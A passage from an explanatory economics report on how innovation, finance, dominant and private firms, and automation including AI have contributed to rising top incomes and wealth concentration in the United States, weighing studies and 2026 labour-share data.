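| Financial professionals | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| All others | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Whole top 1% | 9.2% | 17.0% |

The first two groups account for 60% of the rise, and for 70% of the rise in the top 0.1%. The share of national income going to lawyers in the top 1% grew by 44%, less than the 85% increase for the top 1% as a whole.

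Little of the rise in top incomes went to people whose job titles suggest innovation. With capital gains included, the top 1%'s share of income rose by 11.2 percentage points. Only about 1.4 points, an eighth of the rise, went to entrepreneurs, technical workers, scientists and people in business operations, such as management consultants.

These figures may mean that executives, financiers and lawyers share in innovation rents without inventing anything themselves. An executive decides which inventions to develop, an investor pays for them, and a lawyer protects them. The figures also count some innovators as executives, such as founders who write "chief executive" on their tax returns. Alternatively, these groups may have gained for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as rising share prices, weak control by shareholders, financial deregulation, or the tax cuts and pay bargaining discussed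 later.

The firm studies give the first reading some support. In 2005, a person needed an income of about $340,000 to be in the top 1%, in the 2014 prices that Kline and colleagues use. A raise of $8,100 would take few employees over that threshold, but the owners' gains are much larger. A firm with 25 employees, the median size among firms with valuable applications, earns its owners about $228,000 more a year after an early acceptance. The effect of holding a patent may be three times as large, because many firms that are rejected at first get their patent later, which narrows the difference between the groups. A valuable patent could therefore be enough to put a sole owner in the top 1%.

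Innovation may also raise incomes in occupations that have little to do with it. A dentist can treat only a limited number of patients, but rich patients can outbid others for the best dentist. *The Spillover Effects of Top Income Inequality* presents evidence that rising inequality in general caused most of the increase in inequality among doctors, dentists and estate agents. If innovation made the patients rich, it is indirectly responsible for some of the dentist's income too, but so would be anything else that made them rich.

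### Are executives paid for innovation?

Frydman and Papanikolaou, in *In Search of Ideas* (2018), argue that executives both run the existing business and look for new projects to invest in. A new technology makes that search more valuable immediately, while workers' wages rise only after firms have installed the new equipment. The pay gap between executives and workers should therefore widen when technology offers many new opportunities.

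They test this with pay records for a small group of large companies from 1936 to 2014 and for a much larger group since 1992. When the value of a company's new patents is one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its top executives earn 5 to 7% more. This estimate controls for the company's size, profits and share returns. Controlling for share returns matters because the patent values come from share prices, and many executives are paid partly in shares or options.

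Higher executive pay also predicts faster company growth over the next five years. This fits the idea that companies pay more for executives who find good projects, but a powerful executive at a promising company might also be able to demand more. Frydman and Papanikolaou acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Over the long run, Frydman and Papanikolaou's model produces only about half of the observed swings in the ratio of executive to worker pay. It fits the rise of the 1990s quite well but wrongly predicts that the gap widened in the 1960s and 1970s, when it stayed flat. They suggest that unions, taxes and other institutions, which the model leaves out, held executive pay down.

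*Technological Change and the Growing Inequality in Managerial Compensation* (Lustig, Syverson and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2011) ties the rise to nearly the opposite kind of technological change. Its model assumes that progress has shifted away from technologies that come with new equipment and towards general improvements that existing firms can also use. Successful firms then last longer and build up more know-how, and their managers share in its value. This model also reproduces the rise in managers' pay inequality, so a good fit is weak evidence for either account.

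There is also direct evidence that executives earn money for things they did not do. Bakija and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that executive pay responds as much to luck as to effort. If the whole stock market rises, for example, executives with share options get richer even if their own company has done nothing new. In the study, luck affected pay less at companies with better oversight.

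Differences between countries support the same conclusion. Japanese law banned paying executives in share options until 1997, and Japanese share prices crashed in the early 1990s. In France, options were legal and share prices rose even more than in the United States, but executives earned less than half as much as American executives. These pay practices probably help explain why top incomes rose less in both countries than in the United States.

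There is fairly strong evidence that innovative companies pay their executives more, but much weaker evidence that innovation caused most of the long rise in executive pay.

### Owner-managers

Many top earners run their own business. Bakija and colleagues estimate that about half of the executives, managers and supervisors in the top 0.1% received more business income than salary. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) links 11 million American firms to their owners and studies "pass-through" businesses, whose profits appear directly on the owner's tax return. In a 2017 draft, Smith and colleagues attribute most of the rise in top incomes since 2000 to private business income.

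Such profit could be a return on money invested in the firm or a reward for the owner's work. To tell these apart, Smith and colleagues look at what happens to profits when an owner retires or dies early. They fall by three-quarters, so the economists treat three-quarters of pass-through profit as income from the owner's "human capital". In Microeconomic Insights' *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, this term covers anything inseparable from the owner, including contacts, reputation and skill at extracting rents. An owner whose friendship with a local official brings in contracts therefore has human capital in this sense.

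The typical firms are not technology companies. Retirement Income Journal's *Top earners in US own mid-sized businesses* (2019) gives car dealerships, drinks distributors and large law firms as examples. American states protect some of these businesses from competition. Many states ban car makers that have dealers from selling directly to the public, and many require brewers to sell through distributors. Part of the owners' profit may come from these rules.

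Innovation could still have helped these owners. Smith and colleagues find that the owners' profits grew because their firms became more productive and because the owners kept a larger share of what the firms produced. For example, a car dealer with better software for managing stock might sell more cars per employee. But Smith and colleagues do not measure the use of new technology. They also find that the growth came mainly from higher profitability rather than larger firms, whereas Rosen's superstars earn more by serving a wider market.

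### Finance

Financial professionals received about a quarter of the rise in the top 1% share between 1979 and 2005. In "Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry: 1909–2006", Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef find that finance paid unusually well until the 1930s, lost its advantage after the banking laws of the Depression, and regained it after deregulation in the 1980s. By 2006 its employees earned about 50% more than similarly educated people in other industries, and its top executives earned 250% more than other executives.

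Finance's pay advantage was small in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity grew quickly, so its timing fits regulation better than invention in general. In an earlier version of their paper, which Bakija and colleagues summarize, Philippon and Reshef estimated that rents explained 30 to 50% of the pay gap between finance and other industries since the mid-1990s. A rent here is pay above what a person with the same abilities could earn elsewhere, and it need not come from an innovation.

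But finance and innovation are hard to separate completely. Deregulation allowed banks to develop new products, such as securities backed by mortgages, and computers made it possible to price and trade them on a large scale. These products were innovations too, though few had patents, and some contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Other financiers earn money from innovation outside finance. Venture capitalists buy stakes in young technology companies, and investment banks charge fees when those companies sell shares to the public.

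Finance does not fully explain the link between patents and top incomes in American states, so it is better seen as an additional cause of high top incomes that overlaps somewhat with innovation.

### Dominant firms

Innovation can also enrich owners and executives by moving business towards a few very successful companies. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues make this argument in "The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" (2020), which uses American census data on firms from 1982 to 2012. Their superstar firms are highly productive and spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages than their competitors. When business moves to such firms, the industry's labour share falls even if each firm's labour share stays the same.

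Suppose workers receive 70% of the income produced at ordinary firms and 50% at the superstar firm. If the superstar produces 20% of the industry's income, the labour share is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. If it grows to produce 40%, the labour share falls to 62%. This moves 4% of the industry's income from workers to owners, although each firm still pays workers the same share of its income.

Autor and colleagues find that this shift between firms explains most of the fall in the American labour share, and that the typical firm's labour share hardly fell. Sales concentration also rose more in industries where productivity and patenting grew faster, which supports the view that innovation helped the leading firms to grow. In Aghion and colleagues' model, an innovator takes over its market at a higher mark-up, which has a similar effect.

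Other economists attribute firms' dominance more to weak competition than to innovation. Germán Gutiérrez and Philippon blame much of the rise in American concentration since 2000 on lax antitrust enforcement and barriers to entry. Both explanations can apply to the same firm at different times, since it may become dominant because it has a better product and then stay dominant by buying possible rivals. Its early profits are innovation rents, but its later ones may not be, and tax records do not distinguish between them.

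Dominant firms also do not explain the incomes of many top-earning business owners. In their 2017 draft, Smith and colleagues find that most of top earners' private business income comes from mid-sized firms in industries that are not concentrated. Superstar firms matter more for the pay of executives at large companies and for the fortunes of major shareholders, who receive much of their gain as wealth rather than income.

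## Why do gains from innovation build up as wealth at the top?

Founders' gains count as wealth as soon as their shares rise in value, even if they sell nothing and receive no dividends. A founder who owns a fifth of a start-up valued at $500 million has a stake worth $100 million, but may report only a modest salary as income.

Some of these gains never become taxable income. Owners can borrow against their shares to fund their spending, and when they die their heirs owe tax only on later gains. Since 2010 the United States has also exempted from tax at least the first $10 million of an investor's gain on new shares in a qualifying small company, if the investor holds them for five years. The Treasury economists Abdulrauf, Auten and colleagues (2025) find in *Quantifying the 100% Exclusion of Capital Gains on Small Business Stock* that taxpayers used this rule to exclude over $40 billion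 in 2021. People with average incomes above $1 million accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gains that individuals excluded between 2012 and 2022. Reported income leaves these gains out even though the owners have sold their shares.

The share of US wealth held by the top 1% rose from 23.2% in 1979 to 35.8% in 2015 and was about 35% in 2023, according to the World Inequality Database series used in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026). The Federal Reserve's figures are somewhat lower but also show a marked rise. The 1979 share was unusually low. *Discussion of Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Nukala, 2026) traces the same series back to a peak of 48.7% in 1929 and attributes the later fall to war, high taxes and unions.

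### The shift towards private firms

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist argue that much of the rise since 1979 comes from a change in who produces valuable inventions. Anyone with some savings can buy shares in a company listed on a stock exchange, but shares in unlisted, or private, companies belong mostly to the rich. The top 1% own more than half of all private-business equity, about twice their share of all assets, and the top 5% own more than 80%. These proportions have hardly changed since the late 1970s, so if private firms earn a larger share of innovation rents, more of the rents go to the top.

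Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist estimate each year's innovation rents in three steps:

1. They value listed firms' patents from share-price reactions.
2. Like Kline and colleagues, they use these values to predict what private firms' patents are worth, based on characteristics such as later citations, the number of separate claims and the technical field.
3. They add up the values and subtract that year's R&D spending. For private firms, this spending is the national total minus what listed firms report.

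Innovation rents average about 2% of household wealth a year. Private firms' share of these rents rose from 16.5% in 1979 to 38.9% in 2015. Their share of patents stayed at around 30%, but their patents became more valuable relative to those of listed firms, and they spent relatively less on R&D to get them.

### How much extra return does the top 1% earn?

Suppose that all private innovation rents go to the top 1%, while everyone shares in listed firms' rents in proportion to their wealth. The top 1% then earn an extra annual return:

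extra return = (1 − tax rate) × private share × (rents / total wealth) / top 1% wealth share

The tax rate is the rate on long-term capital gains. The formula divides by the top wealth share because the private rents go to people who own only part of the country's wealth. With rents at 2% of wealth and an illustrative tax rate of 20%, the extra return on the 1979 figures is 0.8 × 0.165 × 0.02 / 0.232, or 1.1% a year, compared with 1.7% on the 2015 figures. The 2015 return would have been 2.7% if the top 1% still held only 23.2% of wealth. As the rich get richer, the same rents increase their wealth by a smaller percentage, which slows further concentration.

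A difference of this size matters because it compounds. Over 36 years, $1 million grows to $4.1 million at 4% a year and to $7.4 million at 5.7%.

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist extend a model by Gabaix and colleagues to calculate the effect on the wealth distribution. In their model, everyone earns the same wage and spends the same fraction of their wealth each year. Random gains and losses on investments move people into and out of the top 1%. Those who drop out take wealth with them, so an extra return at the top raises concentration only up to a limit. The economists choose the spending rate that keeps the top share stable at 23.2% under 1979 conditions, and then put in the actual changes in returns, taxes, growth and innovation rents.

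| Version | Top 1% wealth share, 2015 | Rise since 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 35.8% | 12.6 points |
| Only the top 1% receive private rents | 32.0% | 8.8 points |
| Everyone earns the same average return | 24.2% | 1.0 point |
| Private firms' part of rents stays at 16.5% | 27.3% | 4.1 points |
| Rents stay constant relative to wealth | 25.9% | 2.7 points |

The full model produces 70% of the actual rise, but the shift towards private firms accounts for only part of that. In the last two rows, the top 1% still have exclusive access, but only one of the two trends operates in each row. The growth of innovation rents alone raises the top share by 4.1 points, and the shift to private firms alone raises it by 2.7 points. The remaining 2 points of the model's rise come from the two trends multiplying each other's effects.

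Taxes also affect how much wealth builds up at the top. If the capital gains tax had stayed at its 1979 rate, the model's rise would have been 7.6 points instead of 8.8. If the top 1% had borrowed against their shares and never sold, so that the rate they actually paid fell gradually to zero by 2015, the rise would have been 11.4 points.

### Do only the top 1% have access?

Taken literally, the assumption is false, because people outside the top 1% own a substantial part of private-business equity. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist therefore also give the next 4% of households half as much access, relative to their wealth, as the top 1% have. This lowers the predicted rise to 7.0 points. Also giving the following 5% a quarter as much access as the top 1% lowers it to 6.4 points, which is still half of the actual rise. Nukala objects that they chose these weights instead of using actual ownership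 shares.

American law limits most investment in private companies to "accredited investors", who need a high income or $1 million in wealth apart from their home. A million dollars was roughly the minimum wealth of the top 1% in 1979, but inflation has since brought many more people above it. When everyone with $1 million has access in the model, the rise is only 4.3 points. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist conclude that something other than the law keeps other people out. Nukala suggests that the obstacle may be a lack of contacts, or that most people cannot afford to lose money on a risky company.

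The estimate depends on who owns innovative private firms, and no American data show this directly. The ownership figures cover every kind of private business, including plumbing firms and medical practices. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist argue that the less wealthy mostly own ordinary businesses like these, so ownership of innovative firms should be even more concentrated than ownership of private businesses overall. This is plausible, but pension funds also invest some money in start-ups, and part of their gains goes to people of ordinary means.

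A more basic problem is that people in the model must already be rich to receive private rents, which are then shared out in proportion to wealth. Many founders become rich because of their invention. Their gains also raise the top share, but they bring new people into the top 1% instead of enriching those already there. The model could therefore be about right on how much innovation adds to top wealth and still be wrong about who gains.

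### How reliable are the patent values and the trends?

The prediction of patent values works well on average for listed firms, where economists can check it against share prices, but they have no such check for private firms. If private patents are worth 30% less than predicted, the rise in the model shrinks from 8.8 to 6.9 points. Official figures may also understate private firms' R&D. Holding the ratio of private to listed R&D at its 1979 level gives a rise of 7.8 points, and combining this with a 20% cut in private patent values gives 6.5.

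Nukala also points out that real interest rates fell from about 5% to zero, which raises the present value of future profits even if the profits do not change. A patent that earns $1 million a year for 20 years is worth $12.5 million at a 5% discount rate and $20 million at a zero rate. The fall in rates could therefore inflate the estimated growth of innovation rents. It should affect private firms' share of the rents less, because lower rates raise the value of both private and listed firms' patents.

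Nukala also objects that the best young companies have increasingly stayed private, so private patents may look more valuable only because the mix of private firms has changed. That would be a good reason to doubt that private firms have become better at research, but it hardly weakens the argument about wealth, because the rents go to private owners either way.

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist report a correlation of 0.90 between private firms' share of innovation rents and the top 1% wealth share. This is weak evidence of a causal link, since both series rose over the same decades and their timing differs. Private firms' share fell to 11.9% in 1985, rose to 38.3% by 1995, and then levelled off, while the top wealth share kept climbing. The model predicts a delay because wealth builds up slowly, but many other explanations would fit the two series just as well.

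The 8.8 points come from the model, not from this correlation, but the model leaves out other reasons wealth became more concentrated. Everyone in it earns the same wage and saves the same fraction of their wealth. If rising pay at the top explains part of the increase, it may explain some of the same points. Causation could also run the other way. Nukala argues that richer investors have more money to put into private companies, which can then delay listing their shares. Nukala therefore describes the two-thirds that Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist attribute to exclusive access as a projection, not a causal estimate, and that seems right.

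### What wealthy investors earned from start-ups

Some evidence supports this reverse effect. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal, 2026) studies what happened when the United States expanded the tax exemption for small-company shares in 2009 and 2010. Compared with companies whose shares did not qualify, qualifying companies became more likely to raise money from wealthy individuals and were 5.2 percentage points more likely to remain active private companies.

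Qualifying companies' valuations also rose by 22% relative to those of non-qualifying companies. Investors who had previously backed only qualifying companies then increased their total investment in start-ups by 21% more than those who had backed only non-qualifying ones. Investors thus seem to use gains from private companies to invest further in such companies, which can make wealth more concentrated over time.

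For their main estimate, Gocmen and colleagues use PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, to ask how much smaller the top 0.5%'s share of wealth would be if wealthy individuals had bought listed shares instead of investing in start-ups. By 2022 these individuals' start-up investments since 2004 were worth $327 billion, almost double what the same money would have been worth in the NASDAQ 100, an index dominated by technology companies. A few investors made most of the money. In a typical year the median investor earned close to nothing, but in many years one in 20 at least doubled the value of their investments.

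In the 2026 version, the excess return on start-ups accounts for 26% of the growth in the top 0.5% share between 2010 and 2022. The headline figure in the July 2025 version was 14%, but the two figures measure different things, as the table shows.

| Version | Start-up gains compared with | Part of the growth explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No gains at all | 14% |
| 2025 | Gains on NASDAQ shares | 9% |
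| 2026, gains as recorded | Gains on NASDAQ shares | 5% |
| 2026, gains multiplied by 5.4 | Gains on NASDAQ shares | 26% |

On a like-for-like basis, the estimate fell from 9% to 5%, probably because Gocmen and colleagues had cut their valuation of the investments from $490 billion to $327 billion. They then multiplied all the gains by 5.4, which raised the estimate to 26%. They did this because taxpayers claimed $152 billion in exempt gains between 2012 and 2022, but the investments in the PitchBook database could account for only $28 billion. They infer that PitchBook misses most investments, and assume that the missing ones did as well as the recorded ones.

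This multiplication is questionable because founders and employees can also claim the exemption on shares they receive for their work, rather than through investing in a funding round. Part of the $152 billion is therefore probably not investors' money, and the 26% may overstate what investors gained, although founders' gains also add to wealth at the top.

The excess return on start-ups accounts for 26% of the growth in the top 0.5% share, but that share grew by only 6.8%, from about 22% to just over 23% of all wealth. The excess return therefore added only about 0.4 percentage points, and without the multiplication it added less than 0.1. Start-ups sometimes do worse than listed shares, as they did in 2023. Gocmen and colleagues calculate that similar results every year would have slowed the growth of the top share.

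These estimates are far smaller than Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist's 8.8 points, partly because they cover 12 years instead of 36 and count only returns above those on listed shares. They also leave out the stakes founders keep and the money institutions invest. Wealthy individuals provide only about 6% of start-up funding.

The two studies are still hard to reconcile. American households owned more than $80 trillion in 2015. If innovation rents were 2% of that and private firms earned 38.9% of those rents, private owners gained over $600 billion in that year alone. That is nearly twice what all recorded start-up investments by wealthy individuals were worth by 2022. Either founders and other owners receive by far the largest share of private innovation rents, or the predicted patent values are too high.

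### Why owning shares in every company is not enough

Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2020) argue in *Left Behind* that even a household with shares in every existing company, private ones included, can lose ground when technology advances. Letting everyone buy shares in private firms, which most people cannot do now, would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

In one model, a new project needs an idea and new equipment. The inventor sells the idea to a firm and keeps part of its value. "Inventors" here include founders, early employees, venture capitalists and executives, which covers most people who share in innovation rents other than ordinary shareholders. Nobody can buy a stake in ideas that someone else has not had yet. For example, a talented student cannot sell 10% of any companies they may later start, partly because buyers could not force the student to start one.

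Existing firms can lose value as well. When better technology comes only with new equipment, old machines become no more productive. But new projects need workers, so wages rise and profits from the old machines fall. Firms also expect to profit from future projects, but they must share those profits with inventors, so in the model the total value of shares falls at first. Progress that makes workers more productive with any equipment, old or new, raises share values instead.

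Suppose that 1,000 households each own $100,000 and that in one year 1% of all wealth passes to ten households with successful ideas. Those ten end the year with $199,000 each, and the other 990 with $99,000. Average wealth is the same, but the typical household is poorer. If a burst of innovation doubles the transfer to 2%, the ten end with $298,000 each and the others with $98,000. In reality the economy also grows, so the others may become richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks. At 1% a year, a household that goes 20 years without a successful idea loses 18% of its share.

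For mathematical convenience, Kogan and colleagues assume that every household is equally likely to have an idea, but that a household with ten times the wealth gets ten times as much from it. Innovation in their model therefore gives larger gains to households that are already rich, as it does in the model of Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Kogan and colleagues find that income and wealth inequality rise when the patents of listed firms become more valuable relative to the economy, but this is only a correlation. They also use the model to explain why companies with high valuations and good growth prospects have earned lower average returns than other companies, a long-standing puzzle about the stock market. In the model, shares in such companies do well when new technology makes most households relatively poorer, so investors value them as a kind of insurance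 and accept a lower return. The model reproduces this pattern quite well, but economists have proposed many other explanations for it, some of them unrelated to innovation.

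## Does automation, including AI, send more of the gains to the top?

Automation is innovation that lets machines or software do tasks that people used to do, and it can raise top incomes in ways that new products do not. A company that invents a drug earns an innovation rent and needs workers to make the new product. A supermarket that installs self-checkout machines sells the same groceries with fewer cashiers. The machine's inventor also earns a rent, but the larger effects may be on the cashiers' wages and capital owners' income. Patent counts include both kinds of innovation, so the studies of states and countries cannot separate their effects.

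### Tasks that move from workers to machines

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a large set of tasks, such as welding a joint or answering a customer's call. Firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever cost less. When a machine becomes cheaper, the workers who did the task lose part of their work. But production also gets cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the tasks that people still do. New tasks can also make up for some of the loss, as when computers created jobs for programmers.

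In the simplest model, each task accounts for a fixed share of total spending. Suppose one group of workers does tasks worth 20% of output, and machines take over a tenth of those tasks. The group now receives 18% of output, and the labour share falls by two points. If cheaper production raises total output by 2%, the group's wages fall by about 8% (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918), while everyone else's rise by 2%. The group would break even only if output rose by about 11%. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers but saves little money, such as self-checkout.

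In "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality" (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divide American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex and ethnicity. They estimate how many tasks each group lost to automation by measuring how far the labour share fell in the industries where its members did routine work. These losses account for 50 to 70% of the change in wage differences between groups from 1980 to 2016. An industry's labour share can also fall because its firms face less competition, so Acemoglu and Restrepo check the result against data on robots, software and specialized machinery.

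This estimate is about the gap between, say, high-school dropouts and graduates. We can infer little from it about the top 1%, who receive much of their income from businesses and investments.

### How automation can raise the return to wealth

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, add saving and wealth to the task model. Households earn wages, save, and receive a return on what they own. Each year a household has a fixed chance of losing its whole fortune, perhaps because a business fails or an heir spends everything, and it then starts again with only its wages. Automation affects the top in four steps:

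1. Machines do more tasks, so firms want more capital.
2. Households have to supply that capital by saving. Because some of them lose everything each year, they hold more capital in total only if saving pays better, so the return to wealth rises.
3. Fortunes that survive now grow faster, while the risk of losing them is the same as before.
4. The luckiest households therefore get further ahead of the rest.

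The result follows from one equation. Let K be all capital, W all wages, r the return to wealth and p the yearly chance of losing a fortune. Let ρ measure how impatient people are, and σ how strongly they prefer steady spending. A household's wealth, including the present value of its future wages, grows by (r − ρ)/σ a year. In a stable economy, this growth must replace the capital that other households lose:

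(r − ρ)/σ × (K + W/r) = p × K

Rearranging gives:

r = ρ + p × σ × capital share

The capital share here is rK/(rK + W), the fraction of income after depreciation that goes to owners of capital. Pareto inequality is the growth rate of fortunes divided by the rate at which people lose them, as in Jones and Kim's model, where it is g/d. Here that ratio is (r − ρ)/(σp), which equals the capital share. So in this version, automation raises Pareto inequality of both income and wealth by the same amount as it raises the capital share.

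Moll and colleagues use p = 4.5% and σ = 2. With these values, if the capital share rises from 20% to 30%, the return rises by 0.9 percentage points and fortunes grow by 1.35% a year instead of 0.9%. Pareto inequality rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the top 1% share rises from 2.5% to 4.0% if everyone earns the same wage. Both top 1% shares are far too low, so they later add more realistic differences between investors.

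The higher return also explains how wages can stagnate while technology improves. Productivity gains have to go to someone:

productivity gain = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of capital

The cost of capital is what a firm pays each year to use a dollar's worth of equipment. In textbook growth models, people will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, so this cost doesn't change in the long run. With a capital share of 34.5%, a 2.5% productivity gain would then raise wages by 3.8%. But if the cost of capital rises by 10%, its owners take 3.45 points, more than the entire 2.5-point gain, and wages fall by about 1.5%.

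Shifting income from wages to capital raises top incomes because capital income is more concentrated, but Moll and colleagues show that this direct effect is small. In 1980 the top 1% received 15.3% of US capital income and 8.3% of labour income, so moving one percentage point of national income from labour to capital would have raised their income share by only 0.07 points. A shift of eight points would have added less than 0.6 points, while their actual share rose by about ten points between 1980 and 2012. For automation to explain much of that rise, it must also have made capital ownership more concentrated.

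### How large is the effect?

In their full model, Moll and colleagues let only 6.6% of households invest in businesses. The others lend to these investors by holding safe bonds, so the investors have $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of their own wealth. Some investments do better than others, which lets the model match the Pareto inequality of US incomes in 1980 (0.54).

The economists then increase automation until the capital share before depreciation rises from 34.5% to 42.8%, as it did in American non-financial companies between 1980 and 2014. Workers who do more routine work lose more tasks. The table shows the long-run effects of this automation without any other source of growth.

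| Outcome | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| Wage at the 25th percentile | −10% |
| Wage at the 95th percentile | +7% |
| Total income below the median | −5 to −10% |
| Total income, 50th to 80th percentile | Roughly none |
| Total income, top 1% to top 0.5% | +20% |
| Total income, top 0.1% | +55% |

Pareto inequality rises from 0.54 to 0.65, so the richest tenth of any top group gets about 45% of the group's income instead of 35%. This rise in Pareto inequality is 70 to 75% of the actual increase. Investors' wealth grows faster than the economy by only 0.6 percentage points a year more than before, but the difference compounds.

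These numbers depend on the assumption that automation caused the entire fall in the labour share. Moll and colleagues present this as a what-if calculation and point out that higher mark-ups or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect at the top if they reduced the after-tax labour share by as much. If automation caused half of the fall, its effect on top incomes would be considerably smaller.

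The evidence on returns gives the theory some support. The return on American business capital rose by one to two percentage points over roughly the same period, 1960 to 2020, in which safe interest rates fell by about three. Lower interest rates can raise the return to wealth because investors who borrow pay less interest. Someone with $100 who borrows $30 at 4% and earns 7% on the whole $130 makes $7.90 a year. If the interest rate falls to 1%, they make $8.80. Moll and colleagues estimate that the richest Americans' return has risen by 0.5 to 2 points since the 1980s. In their model, top inequality depends on how far this return exceeds σ times the economy's growth rate. That gap widened by more, 1.5 to 3.5 points, but part of the change came from slower growth, which automation doesn't explain.

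The model fits other facts less well. Top incomes rise much too slowly in it, as they do in the models that Gabaix and colleagues criticized. Wages also contribute almost nothing to the rise of the highest incomes in the model, whereas in reality capital income accounts for only 30 to 70% of that rise, depending on the data used and on whether business owners' profits count as pay for their work.

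### Why does automation grow as wages rise?

Moll and colleagues take the amount of automation as given. Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, ask why inventors turn to it. In their model, inventors can create new products or find ways to automate the production of existing ones. A machine that costs $30,000 a year and replaces one worker saves nothing for a firm that pays that worker $25,000, but it saves $10,000 a year once the wage reaches $40,000. As the economy grows and low-skilled wages rise, a larger share of innovation therefore goes into automation. This raises the pay of skilled workers relative to others and lowers labour's share of income.

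Their model reproduces the paths of both in the United States without assuming any outside change in technology. That doesn't prove that wages caused the shift, and the skill gap the model explains is again mostly below the very top. But the same logic applies to any expensive labour. AI can write software and legal documents, and firms have a stronger reason to automate this work than supermarket checkout work because it pays far more.

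### The record-low labour share

The US labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers*. The 2000 figure comes from a 2017 publication, so later revisions may have slightly changed the size of the fall.

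A different measure shows a similar pattern. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which they fall below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The earlier labour measure differs because it covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their work.

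Both measures count depreciation as part of output. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, so companies have to spend part of their income replacing them. Some of what workers have lost therefore went into new equipment and did not reach the owners as spendable profit.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argued in September 2026 that the productivity gains behind the fall in workers' share of US income mostly predate AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes the gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and slower hiring after the pandemic. Daco thinks workers' share could fall below 50% if the gains remain concentrated in a few firms.

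The timing supports Daco. The labour share was already below 60% in the mid-2010s, years before ChatGPT. Productivity growth is also close to normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The average between 1979 and 2019 was 1.9%.

AI can lower the labour share before it replaces any workers. When companies spend heavily on AI chips and data centres, the firms that sell them earn large profits and employ few people for each dollar of sales. Crosby reports that corporate profits grew by 9% in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody has yet worked out how much of that growth came from AI.

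Even a fall this large has a limited direct effect on the top income share. Based on the 1980 figures above, the 11-point drop since 2000 would have added about 0.8 points to the top 1% share. The effect would be larger today because capital income has become more concentrated.

### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations

There is little sign so far that AI has displaced workers across the whole economy. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said so in a July speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), but added that AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which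 suggests that a weak job market is part of the explanation.

Early experiments found that AI helps the weaker workers within an occupation most. In "Generative AI at Work", Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

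By contrast, when economists offered small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the owners who were already doing well gained and those who were struggling did worse. This is probably because an agent only has to answer the question at hand, while an owner has to judge which advice is worth following.

More equal productivity also doesn't guarantee more equal pay. If each support agent solves 15% more problems but the total number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer agents. Those who remain may have less power to bargain for a raise, because a new hire with the AI assistant can do almost as well. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records, and found in 2025 that AI chatbots had almost no effect on average earnings or hours. Their data predate AI agents that can do a day's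 work on their own, so the effect may be larger now.

None of these studies measures the incomes of the top 1%. An employer that hires fewer junior programmers saves money, but the top income share rises only if the savings reach owners and executives instead of customers.

### Who owns the AI companies?

The clearest gains so far are in share prices, and the owners of shares are mostly rich. The bottom half of Americans own about 1% of US stocks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Among the 50 richest Americans, the median fortune grew by 22% in 2025, while the S&P 500 share index rose 16%. The largest gains went to people with big stakes in technology companies:

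| Person | Gain in 2025 | Wealth at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $187 billion | Over $600 billion |
| Larry Page | $101 billion | $269 billion |
| Sergey Brin | $92 billion | $250 billion |

Page and Brin, the founders of Google, each became almost 60% richer in a year.

The comparison with the S&P 500 somewhat exaggerates the difference if Axios chose the 50 people by their year-end wealth, because people who had a good year are more likely to make the list. Musk's fortune also depends on rockets and cars. These gains are in wealth, not taxable income.

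Axios also reports that the richest tenth of households gained $5 trillion in wealth in the second quarter of 2025, while the bottom half gained $150 billion. The top tenth gained 33 times as much as the bottom half, but it already owned roughly 27 times as much, so its wealth grew only a little faster in percentage terms. Most of the dollar gap comes from who owned shares before the AI boom.

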